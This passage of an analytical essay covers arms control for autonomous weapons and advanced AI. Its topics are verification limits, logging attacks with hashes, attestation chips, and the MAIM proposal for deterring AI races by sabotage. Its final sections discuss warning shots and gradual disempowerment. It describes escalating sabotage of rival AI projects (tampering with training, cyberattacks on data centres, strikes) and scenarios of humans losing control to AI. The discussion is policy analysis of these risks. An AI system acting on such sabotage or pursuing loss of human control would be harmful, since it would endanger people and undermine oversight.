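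| Easy to distinguish, wide use | 16 | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles | Many partial limits, checked by intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to distinguish, wide use | 5 | Cyber weapons; drones since 2006; satellites since 1970 | Almost no agreements |

They call the last group a "dead zone", because checking compliance requires close inspection, and close inspection gives away too much.

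The best evidence comes from technologies whose military and civilian uses became easier or harder to tell apart. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so Washington asked for extensive inspections and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets still launched from open pads. American analysts could tell them apart from a distance, Washington dropped its demand for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Satellites, however, became harder to tell apart from weapons. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The Soviets wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, which Washington considered civilian, and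 three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed. Other things also changed in those years, including the balance of forces and relations between the two countries, so these outcomes can't be explained by technology alone. Vaynman and Volpe do not claim that technology determines the result.

Military drones also became harder to tell from civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe explain in an appendix that until 2006 hardly any civilian drones existed and a military one was easy to recognise. In 1987 a group of states had agreed to restrict exports of drones that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. After the US aviation regulator issued its first commercial drone licence in 2006, cheap civilian models spread, and many differed little from those that armies used. By 2012 the export limits covered only 7 per cent of drone systems, and states reached no new agreements.

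Five episodes is a small sample, though, and some test the theory better than others. One is motor vehicles, which governments had little reason to ban. Another is biotechnology, where states did agree to a ban, the Biological Weapons Convention. Vaynman and Volpe still count this case as support for their theory because states could not solve its verification problems.

Autonomy also fits poorly into the scheme. The dataset leaves out components and add-ons such as guidance packages, on the grounds that they are not weapons in themselves, and software that picks targets is closer to a guidance package than to a drone. A limit on autonomy also requires telling one military drone from another, and the distinction between military and civilian doesn't help with that. Vaynman and Volpe expect the dead zone to defeat international controls on military AI. Detecting software that removes the operator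 from a drone may be even harder than their scheme suggests.

### What inspections give away

In an earlier paper, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), Andrew Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals seldom agree to limit their arms. If arming is wasteful, two rivals should be able to agree on limits that leave both better off, and accept inspections to prove that they comply. Coe and Vaynman argue that the access that proves compliance also helps an enemy plan an attack.

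In their model, one state can secretly invest in arms while the other watches. Let λ be the chance that a round of investment produces the weapon, and τ the chance that the watching state detects an investment that has not succeeded yet. V is the value of the agreement to the two sides, which it creates by sparing them an arms race or a war. G is what the cheater gains from having the weapon, compared with being caught and punished, and k is what the investment costs. Leaving aside the discount for future payoffs, an agreement can hold if

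[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × V ≥ λG − k

The term in square brackets is the chance that the other side discovers the cheating, either because the weapon appears or because it finds the programme first. Suppose V is 10, G is 20, k is 0.5 and λ is 20 per cent. The right side is then 3.5. If the watching state has only spies and satellites, and τ is 10 per cent, the left side is 2.8 and cheating is worthwhile. If inspections raise τ to 30 per cent, the left side is 4.4 and the agreement can hold.

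The formula assumes that everyone learns of the weapon once it exists, which is reasonable for a battleship but doubtful for an autonomous mode in a drone's software. If the finished weapon is as hard to detect as the programme, the term in brackets falls to roughly τ. The left side is then 3, and a state gains by cheating even with inspections.

Those inspections have to be safe for the state that admits them. Coe and Vaynman describe how Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the 1991 Gulf War. It had nothing to hide, but it believed the United States would use the information to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain refused inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept broad limits without them. The great powers did limit their largest warships, which spies could monitor. These two cases and the Cold War account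 for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. Coe and Vaynman therefore think the trade-off between verifying an agreement and protecting the inspected state is the main obstacle to arms control. They also think hawks at home are so powerful mostly because neither side will accept enough monitoring to satisfy the other side's hawks.

Better sensors may not solve this. In *Proving the Negative*, which is mainly about monitoring the training of AI models, Daley (2026) warns that software that finds violations in inspection data can also find secrets in it. A state has to consider what a rival could learn from the data with the tools available in ten years. Daley also recalls that during talks on a nuclear test ban in 1963, Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven, and neither number came from a seismologist. The required level of q is partly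 a political decision, and opponents of a treaty can always ask for a higher one.

States sometimes choose to reveal military secrets. Green and Long find in *Conceal or Reveal?* that, in a long peacetime rivalry, states are more likely to reveal a capability if they can duplicate it and if it is doubtful that the rival could counter it. A state with another way of doing the same job loses less when the rival learns about the first one. Holmes (2020), reviewing their work in *Article Review 145*, adds that a navy can show that its missile hits ships at a given range without revealing how the missile finds them.

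By this reasoning, a state would show off the size of a drone swarm, since a rival can know the size and still not know how to stop the swarm. It would hide the targeting software, since a rival could exploit any flaw in it. An inspector would need to see that software to check whether the state is keeping to a limit on autonomy, so displaying the swarm helps deter an attack but does little to show compliance.

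### Removing the operator with an update

A drone's software might already find vehicles in the camera picture, rank them and draw a box around each. An operator selects one, and the drone then follows the vehicle by itself and dives into it. To remove the operator, a programmer only has to let the software select a vehicle when its confidence passes a certain level. The army could send the new version to thousands of drones overnight and remove it before an inspection.

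Gubrud and Altmann foresaw this problem in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), written for the campaign group that Altmann belongs to. They concluded that nobody could verify that a weapon's software had no autonomous option. Armed forces would refuse to show inspectors their code. Altmann adds in *Verification Is Possible* (2024) that even if they agreed, they could load a different version after the inspectors left.

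Inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used neutron detectors to tell one type of missile from another. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that AI has no equivalent test that experts on all sides would accept. Researchers are trying to work out what neural networks compute by examining their internal parts, but their methods cannot yet give conclusive evidence.

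A ban on all armed drones would be much easier to check, because inspectors could look for bomb bays, guns and attachment points under the wings. But about 40 countries had armed drones by 2024, and Altmann does not expect these countries to give them up.

Gubrud and Altmann placed some hope in testing, arguing that effective autonomous weapons would need large trials without human control, which a state would find hard to hide. This is more convincing for large swarms than for a single drone. An army can test the software on video from ordinary missions, or let it choose targets during a real flight while the operator still makes the decision. An observer of that flight would see a permitted weapon. Even a large swarm trial would show an observer only that many drones flew together, not whether a human or the software was choosing the targets.

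Armies also have strong reasons to switch to autonomous weapons. These weapons resist jamming, and Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* mentions that they may also make up for a shortage of front-line personnel. In the model, these advantages raise the payoff of 4 for arming alone. If it became 5, qS would have to exceed 2, so a penalty of 2 would not be enough even if detection were certain.

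### Checking attacks afterwards

Since inspectors can't rule out an autonomous mode in advance, Gubrud and Altmann propose to check after each attack that a person controlled it. Their scheme works like this:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A computer turns the record into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the original. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
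3. A sealed device with published hardware and software, called a "glass box", stores the hash and the time. It also sends them to a second glass box on the weapon, which records when the weapon fired.
4. An international treaty organisation collects the hashes, while the state keeps the records.
5. Months later, when the information no longer matters for the fighting, the organisation can ask for the record of a particular attack. If it produces the same hash, nobody has changed it.

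The command's timestamp must be earlier than the shot's, and the code's presence on the weapon shows that the two were in contact. The organisation could pick attacks at random or follow up suspicions, for example when weapons reacted faster than a person could, or when a swarm split into more groups than the available operators could have handled.

This deals cleverly with the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, because a state reveals almost nothing until the information has lost most of its military value. It should also be cheap, since armies already record their remote-controlled attacks. The recordings would also show if an operator had approved a strike every second without looking.

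The scheme's main weakness is weapons that lack a glass box. It requires states to register every remotely operated weapon, which might work for a few hundred large aircraft but is much harder for small drones that a workshop can assemble from commercial parts. If one of these kills someone, investigators have to establish whose it was before they can ask for a record. Drones that destroy themselves in the attack have to send their data back just before impact. Jamming could stop that transmission, and a state could blame jamming for a missing record. Altmann acknowledges that the ways of cheating still need systematic study.

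The penalty could also come too late, perhaps a year after an attack that helped to win the war. And the scheme can only check how weapons are used, so a state could faithfully record every attack for a decade while keeping an autonomous version of the software ready for a major war.

In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann argue that such records, together with inspections and national intelligence, would make cheating too risky for its "uncertain and hypothetical military benefits". In the model's terms, they expect qS to be larger than the gain from arming alone. That was easier to believe when the gain was hypothetical. Altmann wrote in 2024 that early models of weapons that search an area for targets may already have been used in Libya and Ukraine, and that the chance to ban them beforehand might be gone within a few years.

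Vaynman and Volpe also suggest limiting behaviour where states can't verify limits on capabilities, though they accept that other states can then respond to a violation only after the damage is done. Some rules survive on this basis, such as the ban on expanding "dumdum" bullets, which states generally respect although it has no verification system. But an army loses little by giving up dumdum bullets, and the benefit of drones that can fight through jamming may be much larger.

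### Proving restraint in advance

Aarne and Petrie discuss chips that could do some of what inspectors cannot. A secure processor beside the main AI chip would report what software the chip was running, in a form that others could check. Two rivals might use such chips to prove that their drones need a person's approval to attack. Either could stop the reports at any time, but the other would notice and could then stop its own. A stricter version would block forbidden software.

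Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the proposal is speculative. They don't yet know how to stop an army from swapping the chip for an unrestricted one when war breaks out, or how to show a rival that the chip controls the drone without revealing how the rest of the drone works. It is also hard to turn "a human must approve" into a rule that a chip can check, because the chip cannot easily tell whether the approval signal comes from a person or from another program.

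A state could also try to make its promises believable by ensuring that it would lose something if it broke them. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States might convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They see two difficulties. The loss has to be greater than what even an aggressive government would expect to gain by breaking its word, because otherwise such a government would make the same promise and break it later. And a rival who trusts today's leaders may not trust their successors. Autonomous drones offer much less than the overwhelming advantage Patell and Guest consider, so a smaller loss might be enough. But a state would lose little by breaking a public promise to keep a human in control if nobody could tell that it had.

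Patell and Guest also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, actions that make it difficult or impossible for a state to do what it has promised not to do. For drones, this could mean building them without a processor powerful enough to recognise targets. An inspector could open a few at random to check, and to break its promise the army would need new hardware rather than an overnight software update. But the drones would be useless when an enemy jammed their radio link.

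## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI programme

A state that can't verify its rival's restraint could threaten to sabotage what the rival is building. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes this for the most advanced AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), echoing the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD).

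MAIM would discourage a state from building a capability, whereas MAD discourages states from using nuclear weapons but leaves them free to build more.

### The act and the threat

MAIM is meant to deter any one state from trying to get superintelligence alone. Superintelligence is AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The most likely route to it is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research completely and each generation designs the next. A lead of a few months might then grow too large for anyone to close.

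A rival would have two reasons to fear this. If the leading state kept control of its AI, it could develop weapons that nobody else could match, and perhaps escape nuclear retaliation. If it lost control, everyone would be in danger. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect the rival to attack the project before it succeeds, in steps of increasing severity:

1. Spies and hackers find out how far the project has got.
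2. Hackers or insiders secretly tamper with the training of a model so that it performs badly. The precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.
3. Open cyberattacks disable a data centre's power or cooling.
4. As a last resort, missiles or other weapons destroy the data centre.

Each step is a warning that worse may follow, and leaves time to negotiate. The threat works mostly by denial, since a state has little reason to race if its project will fail. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, add that the threat can work even if the victim never learns who carried out the sabotage.

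They expect the arrangement to be stable because AI projects are easy to damage. The largest ones need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too big and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would slow a project down. If both sides know that either can derail the other's project, neither has much reason to rush to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja think states will be tempted to sabotage each other's projects anyway, and that agreed red lines, a clear escalation ladder and eventually inspections would make this less dangerous.

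### Why drones fall outside it

MAIM would not stop states from building autonomous weapons. Software that picks out vehicles can run on a small chip aboard a drone, and developers can train it without a giant data centre. Many factories and workshops make the drones. A rival could not end the programme by destroying any single target, and it would have no reason to think that one more batch of drones would give their owner permanent dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call the mass production of drones "near-inevitable" and want states to strengthen their armed forces with AI.

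The threat could still affect later generations of weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja include next-generation drones among the "superweapons" that a superintelligence might help its owner develop, so stopping the superintelligence would prevent or delay those drones. But if the threat deterred two states from racing towards superintelligence, they might spend more on the drones they already know how to build. Destroying a data centre would also not affect the targeting software already installed on thousands of drones.

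### Whether the penalty is large enough

In a 2025 commentary for RAND, a US research organisation, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr point out that a state that halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so a threatened state might as well keep going and hope to avoid sabotage.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose superintelligence would be worth 100 to a state, the programme costs 20, and s is the chance that a rival wrecks it. Racing is worthwhile if

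(1 − s) × 100 > 20

so the threat deters only if the chance of successful sabotage is above 80 per cent. If the attack also does 100 worth of other damage, the threshold falls to 40 per cent. Steps that go beyond spoiling a training run therefore deter much better, but they are also the ones most likely to start a war. The calculation assumes that a state which stops is no worse off than before, which is true only if its rival stops too.

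Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and it might choose less alarming methods than an intelligence recursion. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to slow a race, though rivals would learn those intentions only after the threat had failed to deter.

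In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr also doubts that anyone would believe the threat. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. And a state that reached superintelligence before the attack might be able to block it.

The state under threat can make threats of its own. Mueller's chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to avert attacks on an AI project: protect it, threaten retaliation, or offer rivals something that makes them content to leave it alone. Threatening retaliation is a weak deterrent to secret sabotage because the victim may not know who did it, but a large missile strike would leave little doubt about who was responsible. MAIM's threats therefore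 seem most believable at the lower levels of escalation, where the damage is also smallest.

### Three premises about China and the United States

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into three claims in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence). Delaney takes the United States as the leader and China as the state that feels threatened, and gives each claim a rough probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

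| Claim | Probability | Main reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the US alone develops superintelligence | 70% | China's nuclear weapons might still protect it |
| China responds with attacks that delay US AI by at least six months | 60% | China fears war, or expects to catch up |
| The US backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | Hawks win the argument, or AI work continues in protected sites |

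Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25 per cent. The figures are one person's judgement, but they show how quickly a plausible story becomes unlikely when several claims must all be true. The claims also affect each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

The estimate may be too low in one respect. The second claim requires actual attacks, so it excludes a case in which the United States never races because it expects to be attacked. That would be MAIM's greatest success, and Delaney accepts that it could happen.

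One reason to doubt the first claim is that nuclear arsenals may be resilient to advances in AI. James Fearon, in a chapter of the same collection as Mueller's, expects mutual nuclear vulnerability to persist after AI reaches human level, and Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, think it may. But if China believed that American AI was about to neutralise its missiles, it would have the same motive to attack whether or not the belief was correct.

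On the second claim, Delaney notes that a missile strike on another country's civilian AI projects is far outside current norms. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms follow strategic realities, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also think intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on foreign AI projects or prepare cyberattacks. This makes spying and cyberattacks likely, but leaves open whether a government would bomb a data centre.

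### Recognising the moment to act

In August 1949 the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb. Over the following weeks, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters, but some senior US officials still did not believe it. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Rehman uses this example to show that superintelligence would be much harder to detect, because it would release no such particles. Neither side is likely to know exactly when an AI has begun recursively improving itself, and people may take time to agree that superintelligence exists.

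Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing a red line at a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation with no human involvement. But a company could let AI do half its research, then 70 per cent, then 90, without any single step looking like grounds for war. A data centre used to train the next model may also look, from outside, much like one used to answer customers' questions.

Proponents of MAIM reply that deterrence doesn't need an exact threshold. US generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on American infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested this threat by taking down the power grid. States could likewise start with a vague threat and clarify it through talks and early, limited sabotage. This argument is partly convincing, but a power cut is easy to notice, whereas an attacker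 under MAIM has to judge the progress of research inside a company that may be hiding it.

A state could wait until it is too late to stop a rival's project, or strike so early that it may hit an ordinary commercial one. The RAND commentary warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other almost to the point of paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja accept these dangers but argue that the race to superintelligence would create them with or without MAIM.

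MAIM works best when AI progress is neither very fast nor very slow. A rival might have no time to respond to a recursion that took only days or weeks, while if progress took decades, perhaps no one would gain a lead worth fighting over. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. Mazarr expects slower and more uneven progress, with some fields advancing long before others and no single moment when one state could dominate. In that case, neither side would have much reason to start a war over AI.

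### What deterrence adds if racing is already a mistake

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that states have less reason to race than many officials suppose. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the best human experts in every intellectual field. A state with far better AI might be able to dominate its rivals, but a small lead may not be enough, and rivals can stay close by stealing the leader's models. Racing also leaves less time for safety work and makes opponents more likely to race.

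This weakens the case for both racing and sabotage. If a lead in AI brings no decisive advantage, a rival has little reason to risk war to prevent it. The danger of losing control of the AI would remain, and Hendrycks and Khoja think even the racing state's allies would worry about that.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see MAIM as a temporary measure at best. Bombing a data centre does not destroy the knowledge of how to train models more efficiently. As methods and chips improve, developers will need less hardware to train equally capable models, and they may be able to spread the work across many small sites. Better cyber defences could also rule out the milder forms of sabotage and leave only missiles. A government would then have to choose between doing nothing and committing an act of war, and it might strike the wrong building. They don't reject deterrence, though, because a race also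 carries a risk of nuclear escalation and they can't tell which risk is greater. They prefer international cooperation, with verification and penalties for cheating.

Hendrycks and Khoja also see verified agreements as the goal, and think states will accept inspections only under pressure. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recalls an older proposal that puts the agreement first. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called for an international halt to frontier AI development, with airstrikes on rogue data centres if necessary. An attack to enforce a rule that most states had accepted would be easier to justify than an attack by one state that had decided its rival had gone too far.

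MAIM also creates a practical security problem, because it requires AI projects to stay vulnerable. Delaney notes that a government which wanted it to work would put data centres in remote places, so that attacks killed fewer people, and would avoid the highest level of cybersecurity. But weak security also helps thieves and terrorists. Mazarr instead wants mutual promises not to attack AI, together with dispersed and well-defended data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes making the United States better able to withstand attacks and AI-enabled weapons, without limiting the pace of AI. Mazarr thinks this approach is closer to the nuclear precedent, since MAD rested on each side's second-strike capability. However, it gives up the attempt to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

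### Preventive strikes on nuclear programmes

States have attacked weapons programmes before. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Iraq lost its most visible route to a bomb, but Saddam Hussein then put far more people and money into a secret effort to enrich uranium. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, concluded that Iraq's weapons programme had been drifting and that the attack made Iraq determined to build a bomb. The programme ended only after the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed. Defenders of the raid reply that without it Iraq might have had a bomb by the time of the war.

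Syria reacted differently when Israel bombed a nearly finished reactor there in September 2007. US officials said North Korea had helped to build it. Syria denied that it was a reactor, cleared the site, and is not known to have built another. Israel did not acknowledge its role for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria not to retaliate. Similar secrecy might also limit escalation after sabotage of an AI project, but would be harder to keep if the target were a large data centre in the United States or China.

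Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Those efforts show that an attacker may have to attack repeatedly. Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and installed thousands more. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites.

None of these three countries had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The nearest precedent for MAIM between great powers is the American response to China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. China had no bomb either, but an attack on it was much more likely to start a large war. The Kennedy administration considered crippling the programme and sounded out the Soviet leadership about joint action, but the Soviets showed no interest. The United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

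## Why visible harm might bring restraint and gradual harm might not

Inspections and threats of sabotage influence what one government expects of another. People who think visible harm will bring limits rely instead on how the public will react. *AI Hiroshima (Does A Vivid Example Of Destruction Forestall Apocalypse?)*, an online essay, states this idea plainly. Its writer believes that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 made nuclear war between the superpowers less likely, and asks whether a survivable AI disaster might similarly help prevent a far worse one, but admits to not having researched the question much.

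Political scientists have studied such events since the 1980s under the name "focusing events". Writers on AI usually call them warning shots. For one to end in a limit on weapons, several things have to happen:

1. Something sudden and shocking shows what the weapon can do.
2. The public and officials pay attention.
3. They settle on a shared account of the cause.
4. Leaders come under pressure to act.
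5. Rival governments agree on a limit.

Suppose the shock has happened, and each of the four later steps has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding if the one before it does. The shock then has a 24 per cent chance of leading to an agreement. Three such shocks would have a 56 per cent chance of producing at least one agreement if their outcomes were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because a rivalry that blocks agreement after one disaster is likely to remain after the next.

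### From a shock to a policy

People judge how common a danger is partly by how easily they can think of examples. In a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, Americans thought that tornadoes killed more people than asthma, although asthma killed about 20 times as many. People may also care more about one victim than about statistics. In a 2007 study by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, people who read about a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali gave an average of $2.38 out of $5, while those who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.14. But when Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with about 1,000 people and hypothetical donations, they found no such difference. The argument that vivid harm might bring restraint therefore rests more on evidence about attention than on evidence about giving.

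*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) traces the term "focusing event" to a 1984 book by the political scientist John Kingdon. Co-author Thomas Birkland later defined it more strictly. A potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It harms a particular place or community, or reveals that such harm is possible, and the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time. This timing matters because officials who know about a problem months earlier have time to prepare excuses. A drone swarm attack on an airport would meet the definition.

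The word "potential" is needed because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will attract or how people will interpret it. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events change which issues dominate a policy area. Interest groups then often try to widen the issue or contain it. After a drone attack on an airport, campaigners would blame autonomy, the manufacturer might blame a hacker or a careless operator, and the attacked country's government would blame whoever sent the drones.

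An inaccurate account of a disaster can still turn people against a technology. Mad cow disease spread because farmers fed cattle meat-and-bone meal, a practice that had little to do with genetic engineering. Yet AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists the disease, along with the cloning of Dolly the sheep, among the events behind Europe's turn against genetically modified crops. Opposition rose by double digits in many European countries between 1996 and 1999, and national bans amounted to a de facto moratorium. Similarly, harm done by a remotely piloted drone could set off a campaign against autonomous weapons.

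Kingdon described policymaking as three largely separate streams: problems competing for attention, proposals that experts have already worked out, and politics, meaning who holds office, what interest groups want, and what officials think the public mood is. Large changes become possible when someone joins all three, and the opportunity is usually short. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 10 million gallons of oil off Alaska. The spill broke a long deadlock in the US Congress, which passed a law the next year phasing in double hulls for tankers. School shootings in the United States also draw attention but seldom change the law, because the subject is so divisive that each side fills the debate with its own version of the problem. Autonomous weapons are probably closer to the case of school shootings.

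DeLeo and colleagues also cite research suggesting that these windows tend to open after experience of several events, not just one. This makes the claim that visible harm might bring restraint more plausible over decades than over months, but it also means that more harm would occur before anything changes.

Kingdon was writing about the US government, which can change its own laws without asking a rival. A treaty needs an opening in several governments at once. An accident that frightened all of them might create one, for example if two countries' drone swarms began fighting without orders. A successful attack by one country on another would be less likely to, since the victim would want revenge or better weapons and the attacker would have little to regret.

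### Harm that no single event reveals

Even if every vivid disaster led to a treaty, that would not show that gradual harm leads to none. Autonomous weapons and the software around them could do harm that is imperceptible, delayed or impossible to attribute.

Human approval can become a formality without anyone noticing. Suppose a targeting officer reviews ten proposed strikes in a shift and spends 20 minutes on each. A few years later, the software proposes 200. The officer works as long as before, so has only one minute for each. The rules still require a person to approve every strike, and a photograph of the control room would look the same. Only the system's logs would show the change, and armies keep those secret. If the number of proposals rose by a few each week, even the officer might not notice.

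When these weapons spread to armed groups, the harm comes long after the decision that led to it. For example, a state might develop targeting software and give it to an ally, and a copy might reach a militia some years later. When the militia uses it, the harm may be sudden and obvious, but by then nobody can recall the copies. A focusing event can therefore come at the end of a gradual process, when limits on the original developer no longer achieve much.

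It is hard to attribute particular attacks to a lower threshold for using force. A government that would have used force in four of the next 20 crises if it had to send soldiers might do so in six because it can send drones. Each attack will have its own provocation and public justification, so nobody can say which two would not have happened otherwise. A statistician couldn't be sure that anything had changed, because the difference between four and six out of 20 could easily be due to chance.

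Attribution is difficult outside war too. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites a count of 370 AI incidents in 2025, of which 211 involved malicious actors. It warns that it may be unclear whether a harm is due to an AI system or to its user, owner or manufacturer. If governments based the strictness of their rules on such incidents, someone who wanted strict rules could stage one. People would then have a reason to dismiss a real disaster as fake.

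Part of this problem is institutional. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) explains that regulators and databases differ on whether an AI "incident" requires actual harm or can be a near miss. In aviation, international rules have long required near misses to be investigated without assigning blame, so that airlines and regulators can learn from them. An army could do the same when its drones almost attack the wrong target, though it would probably be reluctant to publish the results.

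Exposure can also make a slow harm suddenly visible. For 40 years, doctors in a US government study in Tuskegee, Alabama, withheld treatment from hundreds of Black men with syphilis to observe the disease. The public learned of it in 1972. Two years later Congress passed the National Research Act, which led to review boards for federally funded research on people. A leaked log showing that officers approved strikes every few seconds might have a similar effect.

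A slow accumulation of cases sometimes leads governments to act without a shock. The H5N1 strain of bird flu infected small numbers of people for several years. DeLeo and colleagues explain that this slow pace gave US policymakers time to reorganise for health emergencies and change the liability rules for vaccines. But the policymakers were preparing for the danger and did little to make it less likely. The equivalent preparation for autonomous weapons would be more jammers and nets, which a government can buy without its rivals' consent.

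### Nuclear war or nuclear winter

In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack objected to the nuclear comparison in *Today's AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in February 2024. They think AI is more like nuclear winter, the cold and famine that would follow if soot from burning cities blocked the sun. Nuclear war kills immediately and obviously, whereas nuclear winter would do harm through a hard-to-predict chain of effects on the climate, harvests and trade. In their view, AI is already disrupting society indirectly, through disinformation, polarisation and fake media. They also worry that picturing AI as a bomb encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race more dangerous.

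Maas (2023) observes that "killer robots" get most of the attention in the debate about weapons, while militaries also use AI in logistics, communications, training and cyberwarfare. A machine that chooses to kill is easy to picture, but a treaty that dealt only with such machines could leave the less visible uses unregulated.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of harm without a single disaster in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that governments and economies serve people partly because they need people, and that this need will fade as AI takes over more work. They apply this argument to soldiers and police. A government that relies on them cannot do too much harm to the population it recruits them from, and some of them may refuse an order. Autonomous units remove both checks, but governments would still buy them for fear of falling behind states that hand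 more power to AI.

Each step in this process could look good. Fewer soldiers would die, crime might fall, and elections would continue. Kulveit and colleagues think that people might therefore fail to notice what was happening or to coordinate against it, and that pressure in one area, such as the economy, would weaken resistance in the others. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes a gradual loss of control with no single defining event, in which small disruptions weaken society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. That catastrophe would be visible, but it would come too late to serve as a warning.

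Not everyone accepts these forecasts. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one, and notes that such accounts assume AI will progress without interruption while people lose influence. Strikes, scandals or a mutiny over the new machines could interrupt that progress, and the public would notice them.

Nuclear winter is a difficult case for the view that only visible harm brings restraint, because it has never happened. According to Informed Comment (2023), the climate scientist Alan Robock and colleagues credit the theory with helping to end the nuclear build-up. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev cited its predictions when they first moved towards cuts in 1986. The world had more than 65,000 nuclear weapons in the mid-1980s and just over 12,000 by 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *X-risk News of the Week* also calls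 fear of nuclear winter one of the driving forces behind the reductions.

The theory of nuclear winter probably helped, but it's hard to say how much. Robock has spent much of his career studying it and may overrate its influence, and the Soviet economy was failing in the same years, which could explain some of the restraint. The prediction also had advantages that warnings about a gradual loss of human control lack. It followed from an event people already dreaded, and the astronomer Carl Sagan could use a computer model's results to describe the dark, frozen aftermath to millions of magazine readers.

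### Five disasters outside warfare

Five past cases give mixed evidence on whether a warning shot would work. They include Chernobyl and the ozone hole, which writers who expect one to work often cite.

| Event | Could people perceive the harm? | Did they agree on the cause? | What governments agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | There was almost none | Yes | No treaty; voluntary safety reviews |
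| Ozone hole, 1985 | Only with instruments | Mostly; the strongest evidence came later | Binding cuts in 1987 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Partly; radiation needs instruments | Yes | Two conventions within five months |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Partly; radiation needs instruments | Yes | A non-binding action plan |
| COVID-19, from 2019 | Yes | On the virus, but not on where it came from | An agreement in 2025, without the US |

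The amount of harm does not explain the last column. COVID-19 killed millions, but the agreement that followed took more than three years to negotiate and has no enforcement powers. Governments agreed to protect the ozone layer even though nobody at the time could identify anyone the ozone hole had killed.

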